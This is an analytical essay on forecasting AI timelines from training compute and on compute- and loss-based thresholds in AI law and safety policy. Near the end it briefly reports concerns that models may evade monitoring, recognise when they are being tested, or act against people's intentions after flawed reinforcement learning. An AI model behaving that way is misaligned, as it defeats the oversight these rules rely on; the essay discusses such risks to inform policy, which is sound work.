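In 2022, Jacob Cannell, a writer on AI and neuroscience, claimed that the ability of the best systems, living or artificial, is proportional to net training compute, the number of operations per step multiplied by the number of steps. For animals, he counted the operations a brain performs before it matures. A honey bee has about 10⁹ synapses, and he assumed that each performs 100 operations a second for 10⁶ seconds, a total of 10¹⁷ operations. His totals were 2 × 10²¹ for a cat, 2 × 10²² for a raven and 10²⁵ for a human. He estimated a 75% chance of human-level AI by 2032, based on the growth of training runs.

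Cannell's evidence is a list of brains and neural networks whose rough order by training compute matches their rough order by ability. But a ranking can't show that ability is proportional to compute, because the order would be the same if ability grew with the logarithm or the square root of compute. Comparing a bee with a program that plays Atari games also takes a lot of judgement. And if ability were exactly proportional to training compute, GPT-5 should have been less able than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI very likely used less compute to train GPT-5. Cannell admits that new algorithms may be necessary, but he thinks that ideas are easy to come by and that hardware is the real constraint.

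Crawshaw (2016), in *Limits of Superintelligence*, had earlier started from nearly the same premise but arrived at a much later date. He holds that machine intelligence is proportional to the number of transistors or, more exactly, to how often they switch. In 2012 a neural network trained on 16,000 processor cores had convinced him that human-level AI was coming soon. Four years later he changed his estimate from years to decades because he believed that Moore's law, the steady shrinking of transistors, had ended. Without it, each unit of energy would yield a fixed amount of intelligence, apart from some gains through better engineering, and progress would depend on how much industry could build. He expected a superintelligence to need terawatts of solar panels and imagined building it on the dwarf planet Ceres.

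Cannell also thought that Moore's law was close to its end, but drew the opposite conclusion. He argued that chips were running into the same physical limits that constrain the brain, so they must already be nearly as efficient. He thought developers could reach human-level training compute by buying enough existing chips. Crawshaw's forecast depended on treating better software as a minor correction. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that better methods now cut the computation needed for a given ability about sixfold each year, so over ten years they could matter far more than transistor size.

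## Forecasts from the growth of training compute, 2018 to 2026

Crawshaw expected AI progress to slow because transistors had almost stopped shrinking. Two years later, OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) reported that the computation used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, rising more than 300,000-fold. That growth was much faster than transistor improvements could explain, since a doubling every two years, a common version of Moore's law, would have produced only a 7-fold increase.

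OpenAI expected its estimates to be right to within a factor of two or three, a small error compared with a 300,000-fold rise. Better chips accounted for part of the growth, but most came from researchers paying to use more chips at once.

### Opposite conclusions from the same curve

OpenAI saw the trend as a reason to prepare for systems far more capable than those of 2018. Greg Brockman, then its chief technology officer, used it to argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual work people can do, might be near. Garfinkel, in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, thought the same data could just as easily support the opposite conclusion, because if computation had grown faster than people realised, each increase had produced less progress than they thought.

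Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best AI systems gained 11 points of ability in those six years. Someone who thinks that computation grew 7-fold will conclude that each tenfold increase added 13 points, while someone who knows that it grew 300,000-fold will conclude that each added only 2. If computation then grows only 7-fold over the next six years, the first person will expect another 11 points and the second fewer than 2. Garfinkel added that in other fields, such as drug development, people usually treat fast-rising research costs as bad news.

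*On AI and Compute* (2019) traces the disagreement to how well researchers can measure what their systems can do. If researchers already knew how capable their systems were, the news about computation could only lower their opinion of the methods. If they had only a rough idea, the systems might be more capable than they had seemed. The post accepts that Garfinkel's reading is probably the better default, but argues that past returns matter less if computation is about to reach the level of the human brain.

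Garfinkel had considered this reply. He wrote that it would require someone to estimate how much computation human-level AI needs without relying on the trend, show that that much computation would become available before growth stopped, and argue that having it would be nearly enough to achieve human-level AI. He doubted that anyone could do all three convincingly.

Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, calculated how long the growth in training compute could last. The largest project, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, had probably cost about $10 million, and at the current trend the cost would rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. It would pass $20 billion, about a year's research budget at Amazon or Google, in roughly four years, and $200 billion, or 1% of American GDP, in five or six. Much cheaper specialised chips might extend the growth by three or four years.

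The trend ended much sooner than that. *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (2021) found that the compute used in the largest training run doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, compared with about ten times in the three years before. Staying on the trend would have required a run 100 times the size of GPT-3's. The summary of Heim's *Transformative AI and Compute*, using data up to mid-2021, puts the doubling time since 2012 at 6.2 months. That is 3.8-fold growth a year, compared with more than tenfold under the original trend.

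Garfinkel and Carey were therefore right that the growth was unsustainable, but the slowdown did not bring the disappointment that Garfinkel thought likely. AlphaGo Zero, which could play Go, used 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP by Carey's figure. GPT-3 used only about twice as much and could write essays and simple programs. Developers had moved their computation to a task with much wider uses, and nobody could have predicted that from a curve that tracked only the largest training run in any field.

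### How Cotra arrived at 2052

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, attempted the argument that Garfinkel thought so difficult. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimated when someone could afford to train "transformative AI", meaning AI with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution. Such AI would have to be capable of raising world economic growth from 2–3% a year to 20–30%.

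She started from Carlsmith's estimate that the brain does about 10¹⁵ operations a second. She raised it to 10¹⁶ because AI designs seemed somewhat less efficient than the brain. Existing networks suggested that a model running at that speed would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. She then estimated its training compute with the formula

training compute = F × H × K × P^α.

F is the number of operations the model performs per second of experience, and P is its number of parameters. H is the "effective horizon", which is roughly how many seconds of experience it takes to measure whether the model did well. The model must train on K × P^α such horizons, where K and α are estimated from past experiments.

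If F is 10¹⁶, H is one second and the model needs 10¹⁵ horizons, training takes 10³¹ FLOP. If the model must work for a day to learn whether it succeeded, each horizon lasts 86,400 seconds, and training takes almost 10³⁶ FLOP. Cotra called the horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty and thought anything from one second to several years was plausible.

She also derived three requirements from biology in other ways. The table uses the rounded figures and weights from the blogger Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022). All the requirements assume the training methods of 2020.

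| Anchor | Assumption | FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network that gets feedback within minutes | 10³⁰ | 20% |
| Medium horizon | The same network, with feedback within hours | 10³³ | 30% |
| Long horizon | The same network, with feedback after years | 10³⁶ | 15% |
| Lifetime | As much computation as a brain does while growing up | 10²⁴ | 5% |
| Evolution | As much as all nervous systems have ever done | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
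| Genome | As few parameters as the human genome, with a long horizon | 10³³ | 10% |

The evolution figure multiplies 10¹⁶ seconds by 10²⁰ animals alive at any time and 10⁵ operations per second for each animal. It treats every animal as a nematode, a tiny worm, because nematodes are so numerous. Cotra's median estimates for the three horizons range from about 10³¹ to 10³⁸, somewhat higher than Alexander's figures. Epoch AI explains that she reserved the last 10% of the weight for the possibility that all the anchors are much too low.

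Cotra forecast three trends to turn a compute requirement into a date. She expected the price of computation to halve every 2.5 years and the computation needed for a given result to halve every two to three years. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?* reports that she expected spending on the largest training run to reach $1 billion in 2025, double every two years until 2040, and eventually level off at 1% of GDP.

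The following table applies these inputs to a training run that requires 10³³ FLOP, with both halving times set at 2.5 years. In 2020 a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the run would have cost $10 quadrillion.

| Year | Cost of the run | Largest amount anyone would spend |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $625 trillion | $1 billion |
| 2030 | $39 trillion | $6 billion |
| 2035 | $2.4 trillion | $32 billion |
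| 2040 | $150 billion | $180 billion |

Under these simplified assumptions, the run becomes affordable around 2040. Cotra's overall median was later because she gave substantial weight to larger requirements. In her full model, the chance of transformative AI was 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

The date depends heavily on the efficiency forecast. If better methods tripled training efficiency every year and nothing else changed, the run in the table would become affordable around 2030. Cotra based her forecast mainly on Hernandez and Brown's 44-fold efficiency gain in image recognition, which implies that the compute needed halves every 16 months. She forecast slower progress for transformative AI because she thought researchers would improve faster on a narrow, well-defined test. She also wrote that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends."

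### Objections to the model and a defence

*Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) rejects using the brain to forecast AGI. In passages that Alexander quotes, Yudkowsky points out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would predict AGI for the year when computers can draw 20 watts. People see the mistake there because they know that brains and chips use energy differently. They don't know how the brain uses computation or how the first AGI will, so in his view they can't use one to estimate the other.

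He also denied that a steady rate of efficiency gains could represent the effect of new ideas. If the computation needed for a task halved every two to three years, the methods of 2006 should have been able to match AlphaGo with only 8 to 16 times as much computation, which he thought absurd. The evidence on algorithmic progress supports him. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, at the computing scale of 2023, replacing LSTM networks with Transformers alone increased efficiency by a factor of several hundred.

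Carl Shulman, a researcher who commented on the essay, defended its emphasis on hardware. He argued that over the history of AI, computation had grown by many orders of magnitude and the number of researchers by only a few orders of magnitude, and that more computation also helps researchers find better methods. Another commenter, Mark Xu, suggested that each method works well only over a certain range of computation, and that researchers find the next method soon after they have the hardware for it. Vanessa Kosoy asked why different methods should all lie on one smooth curve. If Xu is right, a forecaster can treat new ideas as part of a steady trend, but can't tell from his explanation how much computation the last step will need.

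Yudkowsky also cited "Platt's law", the half-joking rule that every forecast puts human-level AI thirty years away. Cotra's median was 32 years away. Moravec had also started from estimates of the brain's computing power, and his dates for AI abilities were too early. Yudkowsky nevertheless expected Cotra's date to be too late, because he thought that if deep learning would not produce human-level AI until the 2050s, researchers would find a better method before then.

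Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's co-chief executive, replied that Yudkowsky had misread the model's purpose. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, he calls the model the best method available for a best guess, but he values it mainly for setting bounds. The model estimates when one very expensive route to AI will become affordable. By then, somebody will probably have taken that route or found a cheaper one, so the date is a soft upper limit. Yudkowsky's objection that AI may arrive by another route therefore doesn't count against that limit.

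Yudkowsky replied that a limit holds only if the compute-heavy route works, and he suspected that it wouldn't. He guessed that a GPT network scaled up to the size of a brain would stop improving at about the level he expected of GPT-4. That guess now looks wrong. The networks have changed since GPT-3, and later models owe part of their ability to reinforcement learning and longer answers, but pretraining has improved too. Figures that OpenAI published in November 2026 put the pretraining loss of a newer model at about 0.76, against 0.91 for GPT-4.

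Karnofsky's defence treats the date as only an upper limit, but Cotra presented it as a rough central estimate. Although she knew that her method might give dates that were too late, she thought there were also reasons they might be too early. AI that arrived in 2032 would be consistent with an upper limit, but the central estimate would still be 20 years too late.

nostalgebraist objected that the model was little more than an assumption that Moore's law would continue. If computing gets cheaper for long enough, it will eventually pass any requirement, even one as large as a rerun of evolution. He added, almost in passing, that the efficiency forecast relied on one paper about image recognition. He did not blame Cotra for admitting this, but he thought she had spent her time on the wrong parts of the model. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* makes the same complaint: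 she put most of her effort into the requirement and relatively little into the growth rates.

### Davidson adds feedback

Cotra's model does not include AI helping to build better AI. Tom Davidson added this in a 2023 model, which he summarises in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*. He assumed that training AI that can do every intellectual task takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as training AI that can do 20% of them, weighted by economic value. The share of tasks that AI can do rises gradually between these two points.

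As that share rises, two kinds of feedback speed up progress, as *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* explains. Impressive results persuade investors to pay for larger training runs, and AI does more of the research into chips and methods. Effective compute growing 2.5-fold a year would take ten years to rise 10,000-fold, but with feedback it takes less time.

If the training compute needed for full automation stays the same, narrowing the gap between it and the compute needed for AI to do 20% of tasks delays full automation. AI reaches the 20% level later, so it has less time to help with research along the way.

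Davidson's changes moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043. But according to Open Philanthropy, his model still assumes that developers reach AGI by improving and enlarging current machine learning systems, not by discovering a new kind. Yudkowsky's main objection therefore also applies to his model.

### Checking the growth rates

In 2025 John Crox compared Davidson's inputs with newer measurements by Epoch AI. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander, 2026) used this comparison to assess Cotra's model too. By Alexander's account, Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute, which combines physical computation with the efficiency of methods, to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Physical computation grew 3.6-fold a year, and methods became 3.0 times as efficient each year instead of the expected 1.3 times.

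The error is larger in Crox's own figures, which are about 2.5-fold a year for Davidson's model and about 12-fold for the measured rate. Cotra's inputs for the years after 2025 also multiply to about 2.5-fold a year, although she expected spending to grow faster before then. Measured in logarithms, the efficiency forecast accounts for about 77% of the gap between Alexander's two rates and 53% of the gap between Crox's.

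The forecasts for the other inputs were more accurate. Cotra expected someone to spend $1 billion on a training run in 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5, released that February, cost about $400 million to train.

According to Alexander, AGI in Cotra's model requires about twelve orders of magnitude more effective compute than GPT-3. If effective compute grows g-fold a year, reaching that level takes 12 / log₁₀(g) years.

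| Yearly growth in effective compute | Years to grow by a factor of 10¹² | Extra years if the requirement is ten times higher |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold (expected, Crox) | 30.2 | 2.5 |
| 3.6-fold (expected, Alexander) | 21.6 | 1.8 |
| 10.7-fold (measured, Alexander) | 11.7 | 1.0 |
| 12-fold (measured, Crox) | 11.1 | 0.9 |

Counting from 2020, the expected rates give dates of about 2050 and 2042, and the measured rates give 2031 or 2032. An error in a growth rate has such a large effect because, unlike an error in the requirement, it compounds. After ten years, efficiency gains of 3.0-fold a year instead of 1.3-fold make a difference of about 4,300-fold.

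The choice among the anchors mattered, though Alexander concludes that it hardly did. A tenfold error would make little difference, but the short and long horizons are six orders of magnitude apart, which is nearly 6 years of growth at the measured rate and 11 to 15 at the expected rates. The lifetime and evolution anchors are 17 orders of magnitude apart, or about 16 years even at the measured rate.

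When Crox put Epoch AI's growth rates into Davidson's model, the predicted date moved only from 2040 to late 2034. Alexander attributes a date of 2030 to Epoch AI's numbers, but Crox also cut the requirement from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² effective FLOP. He judged that the best AI systems of late 2024 could already do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, and used Davidson's assumptions to work out how much more effective compute they would need to do all of them. With both changes, the model predicted full automation in late 2028, and Crox's average across several scenarios was 2030.

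The 2.5% figure was a judgement, and Crox thought anything from 1% to 10% was reasonable. About half of the shift from 2040 therefore comes from measured growth rates and the rest from a new guess about the requirement. Alexander is right that correcting the growth rates would have made the forecast much better, but that does not confirm the 2030 date.

### What has been tested so far

Nobody had built transformative AI by late 2026, so the forecasts remain unresolved. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* is therefore premature in calling Cotra's forecast bad and Yudkowsky's much better, although most forecasters now expect AGI well before 2052. Yudkowsky also gave few numerical forecasts that anyone could score. The clearest was an even-odds bet on 2030, which he did not make entirely seriously.

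Alexander defends the anchors partly by pointing out that the highest and lowest cancel out, so removing them barely changes the result. The same post replies with a stronger criticism of the method, that a process that produces absurd estimates, such as one dominated by nematodes, gives little reason to trust the estimates in the middle. Averaging reduces error when several methods measure the same thing with independent mistakes, but Cotra's anchors are different guesses about what AI requires, and they could all be wrong.

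People can test some estimates of the training compute needed for transformative AI, called anchors, before it arrives. If a training run passes an anchor without producing transformative AI, that anchor was too low, at least for the methods in use. The lifetime anchor of 10²⁴ FLOP failed this test, since GPT-4 used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, according to outside estimates, and did not transform the economy. Higher anchors remain untested until training runs reach them, and one could be proved too high only if transformative AI arrived before runs reached it.

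Even deciding whether a run has passed an anchor can be difficult. The anchors assume 2020 methods, so a forecaster has to multiply the compute of a 2026 run by six years of efficiency gains. Suppose a developer uses 10²⁶ FLOP, the upper end of the range for most Claude models of 2026. At Epoch AI's older estimate of 3-fold gains a year, the run is equivalent to 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP with 2020 methods, well below the short-horizon anchor of 10³⁰. At Ho and colleagues' later estimate of 6-fold a year, it is equivalent to almost 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP and has passed the anchor.

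The measured growth rate is uncertain for the same reason, and physical computation is also hard to track. A rise from GPT-3's training compute to 10²⁶ FLOP over six years is growth of only 2.6-fold a year, while Alexander reports 3.6-fold. Anthropic's largest models may have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, but the gap between these rates shows that outsiders can measure even the inputs only approximately.

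*XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports that when researchers put growth estimates from forecasters in a tournament into Cotra's model, it gave a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070. When asked directly, the median forecaster put the chance at 3.75%. The forecasters apparently doubted that the computation in Cotra's model would be enough for transformative AI, and measuring growth rates can't settle whether they were right.

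Alexander draws a different lesson from a criticism by Marius Hobbhahn of the safety organisation Apollo Research, who objected that the model treated growth rates as single numbers. Cotra gave a wide range for the requirement but not for the efficiency rate. A range for both would have shown how much the forecast depended on efficiency and given more weight to early dates. Her model gave a less than 10% chance of AGI by the date forecasters now treat as most likely.

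### If growth in computation slows

Recent forecasts have returned to the question Carey asked in 2018. Crox expected physical computation to keep growing at its current pace only until around 2030. After that, each leading company would need to spend close to $1 trillion on data centres to train and run its next models. He estimated that energy would become a serious constraint on training runs at about 10²⁹ FLOP, chip production and data at about 10³⁰, and communication between chips at about 10³¹.

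How much such a slowdown would delay progress depends on how quickly methods improve. In Davidson's model, better methods come from research, which needs both people and computation for experiments. Each doubling of these inputs brings 1.25 doublings of efficiency. With inputs growing 2.4-fold a year, efficiency grows 3.0-fold (2.4^1.25). If inputs grew only 1.5-fold a year, efficiency would grow 1.66-fold.

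The table shows how long effective compute would take to grow 10,000-fold, the increase Davidson assumed was needed to go from AI that can do a fifth of intellectual tasks to AI that can do all of them. The estimates exclude any speedup from AI itself.

| What happens | Physical growth a year | Efficiency growth a year | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 3.6-fold | 3.0-fold | 3.9 |
| Only physical computation slows | 1.5-fold | 3.0-fold | 6.1 |
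| Research slows too | 1.5-fold | 1.66-fold | 10.1 |

The slowdown adds about two years if methods improve independently of hardware, and six if research slows with the hardware. There is evidence for both cases. Kaplan thinks the frontier may not need ever larger training runs, while Gundlach and colleagues warn that researchers who can't do such runs may overlook good methods.

Crox's scenarios show how much these assumptions matter. In the central scenario, yearly growth in physical computation falls from 4-fold to 2.5-fold by the early 2030s, and efficiency growth falls from 3-fold to 2.25-fold. The slowdown makes little difference because, in this scenario, AI can do all research tasks by 2028, before most of the slowdown happens. An aggressive scenario with no slowdown predicted full automation by the end of 2026. With less than a month left, AI is still far from that.

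In the conservative scenario, growth in physical computation falls to 1.5-fold a year, methods improve only 1.5-fold a year, and full automation requires 10³⁵ effective FLOP. It still arrives around 2036, because AI systems speed up research so much that developers can train far better models in existing data centres. Even this forecast therefore depends on AI finding large improvements in methods without a matching increase in hardware. If research experiments need much more computation, the date would be later.

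## Computing power as a threshold in AI law and safety policy

Several governments have adopted compute thresholds, which are amounts of training compute above which a developer takes on legal duties. A government that underestimates progress in methods has to amend the law to correct its threshold, while a forecaster who makes the same mistake can publish a new date.

### Why lawmakers chose training compute

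Lawmakers wanted rules that applied only to the most capable models, but most measures of ability can only be taken after a model has been trained. Training compute can be estimated earlier. Once a developer has chosen the number of parameters (N) and training tokens (D), it can calculate the compute as roughly 6 × N × D operations and notify a regulator before training starts.

Reporting the figure also takes almost no effort. Companies already know how much compute they used for each model and could publish it right away, as Ritchie (2026) argues in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*.

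The price of computation limits how many developers the rules affect. At DeepSeek-V3's efficiency and DeepSeek's assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $17 million, and a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $170 million. Few universities or start-ups can spend $170 million on one run, so a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP exempts nearly everyone without naming any company.

### The thresholds in December 2026

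President Biden set an early threshold in an October 2023 executive order, which required companies to tell the government about training runs above 10²⁶ operations and to share the results of safety tests. Models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, had a lower threshold of 10²³ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

| Rule | Line | Main duties | Status |
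|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new frontier model, report serious safety incidents within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | Similar to California's, but with 72 hours to report an incident | Takes effect in January 2027 |

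The Commission presumes that a model above the EU threshold poses "systemic risk", but the developer can argue that its model does not. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing such a risk.

California's SB 53 also requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. A state agency must review the law's definitions every year. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and amendments in 2026 brought it close to SB 53. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), how California applies its law will also affect other governments.

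The EU and California both count the computation used for reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, so a developer can't stay under their thresholds by moving computation from one to the other. This partly answers Caputo's warning about laws built around pretraining. The EU also counts the computation used to generate synthetic training text. Neither the EU nor California counts the computation a model uses to answer, although a model that reasons for longer can do more.

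### A first filter, and its critics

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made the fullest case for thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They argue that more training compute usually makes a model more capable, and that more capable models usually have more potential for harm. Outsiders can also check a claim about compute against the developer's chips, and a developer can't easily cut its compute without weakening the model. Heim and Koessler would use a threshold only to choose which models to examine more closely. Tests of the finished model would then determine which precautions it needs.

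Wrongly flagging a harmless model does little damage, since its developer only has to run some unnecessary tests. The more serious error is missing a dangerous model that falls below the compute threshold, because nobody is then obliged to examine it. Mertens and colleagues found that models with equal training compute can differ widely in ability, so such misses are likely.

Sara Hooker, who then led the research arm of the AI company Cohere, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relation between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast for a fixed threshold to work. She pointed to small models that outperform much larger ones. For example, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 did better than Falcon 180B, which was released about seven months earlier and used about five times as much training compute by the usual formula. She preferred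 a threshold that changes with the field, such as a percentile of recent models, combined with other measures of risk.

Heim and Koessler can accept much of this, because they also want regulators to update the threshold and combine it with other evidence. The Commission can also designate smaller models, which partly makes up for what the threshold misses. A moving threshold also has drawbacks. If it is set as a percentile, it always covers some models, even in a year when none is dangerous, and a developer can't know before training whether its model will be in the top group.

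California's governor, Gavin Newsom, raised an objection similar to Hooker's in September 2024. He vetoed a bill with a 10²⁶ threshold, partly because small, specialised models might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same threshold but lighter duties. A misplaced threshold does less damage if crossing it leads only to reports and safety plans than if it leads to a ban.

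Training compute can itself be miscounted. DeepSeek-V3's training compute was only about a third of the EU threshold, but an official who overcounted the model's active parameters, as Mertens and colleagues apparently did, would place it well above the threshold.

### Better methods and a fixed line

Suppose a developer trains a model in 2026 with just over 10²⁶ FLOP, enough to count as a frontier model under California's SB 53. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given result threefold each year, another developer can match it in 2028 with 10²⁶ / 3², or about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The second model is as capable as the first but does not count as a frontier model under the law. The table also shows the sixfold yearly gain that Ho and colleagues estimated.

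| Years later | Compute for the same result, threefold gains | Compute for the same result, sixfold gains |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²³ |

The model falls below the EU threshold in the third year at the slower rate and in the second year at the faster rate. A small model trained to imitate a large one can fall below a threshold even sooner. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered some models trained this way.

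A legislature that wants to cover a fixed level of AI ability has to keep lowering its computing threshold, while one that wants to cover only the few leading developers has to raise it as training runs grow. In the autumn of 2026, people in Washington were arguing for both approaches.

Anthropic drafted a federal bill that would treat models above 10²⁵ FLOP as frontier models. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objected that this would eventually cover start-ups far below the frontier (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). He later put the leading models at roughly 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the draft put the company's published ideas into legal language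 for a few congressional offices. Mowshowitz quotes this reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026) and rejects the draft even as a compromise.

### Frontier models below 10²⁶ FLOP

Four days after Sacks gave his figure, Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. For those models, a threshold of 10²⁵ is less than ten times too low by Sacks's standard, rather than a hundred. His concern about start-ups is still reasonable, because many could raise $17 million for a training run. But a legislature can protect small companies without changing the compute threshold by adding a revenue or spending condition, as California does for its strictest duties.

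The disclosure also means that most of these Claude models are not frontier models under SB 53, so Anthropic does not have to publish a report on each one. California's incident-reporting requirement is also tied to frontier models. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said that relying on the 10²⁶ line alone meant the rules did not cover an incident connected with Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

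Anthropic called a threshold of 10²⁶ operations a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently than they do. This is a good reason to take the recommendation seriously, although 10²⁵ will become outdated in the same way as 10²⁶.

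### Agreements that rely on counting chips

Some proposals for international agreements would control AI by monitoring large collections of chips. Under one of them, Plan A, developers would share improvements in methods publicly. backslashN explains that this seemed safe because inspectors would monitor every cluster large enough to use the improvements. If frontier models need less than 10²⁶ FLOP, smaller, unmonitored clusters may soon be dangerous too.

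An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision. At 40% of that speed, training takes the following numbers of chips:

| Training compute | Chips for a three-month run | Chips for a one-year run |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 96,000 | 24,000 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 32,000 | 8,000 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 3,200 | 800 |

A country could hide 800 chips far more easily than 96,000. Inspectors would also need to know what precision a secret project used. In a reply on backslashN's thread, Vladimir Nesov notes that older Nvidia chips do twice as many operations a second at 8-bit precision as at 16-bit, while the new Rubin chips do 4.4 times as many.

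Nesov is less worried than backslashN because the most dangerous abilities may appear only in the largest models. He guesses that Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. If the methods of 2026 are three times as efficient, a secret project would still need 10²⁶ FLOP to match it. This is a fair reply for the present, but if efficiency keeps tripling every year, 10²⁵ FLOP will be enough in about two years. Another commenter in the thread concludes that a pause could not last as long as Plan A assumed.

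A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, less than twice Chinchilla's total, and restrict research into better methods. The research restrictions would be much harder to enforce because inspectors can't count ideas the way they count chips.

### Limits set by loss

In November 2026, Pachocki proposed that AI developers set shared limits based on loss and other measurements. Companies would first publish their losses and work out how to compare them. They would then agree on the limits, and each would promise not to cross one until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. One possible condition for crossing a limit is a new generation of tools for monitoring a model's written reasoning, according to 杨 (2026), *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线*.

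Loss has one clear advantage over training compute in that it reflects better methods and data. A model that reaches a loss of 0.70 with a tenth of the expected computation still reaches the limit. Mowshowitz quotes Tenobrus, a METR employee speaking personally, who for this reason considers loss a better basis than compute, though perhaps not exactly the right one.

The pace of progress would determine how often developers had to stop. If limits were set 0.05 apart, a developer progressing at the rates Cotra and Denain measured at OpenAI would take more than two years to get from one limit to the next at the pace before February 2026, but less than four months at the pace since then.

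Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures but raised three objections to a limit based on loss (凤凰网科技, *Anthropic回应AI限速设想*, 2026). The first is that loss does not measure what a model learns through reinforcement learning. The table applies a hypothetical limit of 0.89 to figures from *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026). The scores come from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

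| Model | Loss | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 | Allowed |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 | Allowed |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 | Allowed |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 | Stopped |

The limit blocks GPT-4.5 but allows the more capable o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show the same pattern, scoring 130, 133 and 140 at nearly the same loss. Kaplan concludes that loss gives a minimum for a model's ability but no maximum. A low loss is therefore a good reason to examine a model, but a high loss is not a good reason to skip the examination.

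His second objection is that a developer could make its loss look worse with almost no effort and without weakening the model. For example, it could split text into longer tokens, which raises the loss per token even if the model predicts the text equally well. Regulators could prevent this by measuring loss per character, but a developer could also postpone some of the training until after the measurement. Training compute is harder to manipulate in this way, because using less of it normally produces a weaker model.

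Kaplan's third objection is that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has thousands of practice tasks, called environments, for this training and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. The EU and California thresholds do not create this incentive, because they also count the computing power used for reinforcement learning. According to Lorica, Kaplan is also concerned that companies waiting at a limit could use the time to find better ways to train.

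These objections are strong against a limit based only on loss, but weaker against Pachocki's proposal, which also includes other measurements. He did not specify a full set.

### Several measures, or a limit on research itself

Kaplan would track loss together with three other things:

- the finished model's general ability, for example on the Epoch Capabilities Index
- its ability to evade monitoring
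- how much AI is speeding up AI research

He also wants independent auditors to work inside the companies, because outsiders cannot test unreleased models. These measures would catch a model like o3. But the two tests of the model can only be run once it exists, so they lack the main advantage of training compute. They may also become less reliable, since Pachocki expects models to get better at recognising when someone is testing them. Regulators could still use a compute threshold to decide in advance where to send the auditors.

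Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would instead limit the total compute a company uses to make AI more capable, including its experiments. A company could not avoid such a limit by keeping its final training run small. Deciding which work counts is difficult. The simplest rule would count everything a company does, but Westover and Sheffield want to exempt some safety work and some product work. In doubtful cases they would count the work, because they think missing an activity does more harm than counting one by mistake.

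A California bill introduced on 7 December 2026, SB 27, takes a similar approach. According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), it would apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and have spent over $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past year. The spending condition addresses Sacks's objection about start-ups. These developers could use only a set percentage of their compute for frontier research, and would have to wait before using a new model to automate that research.

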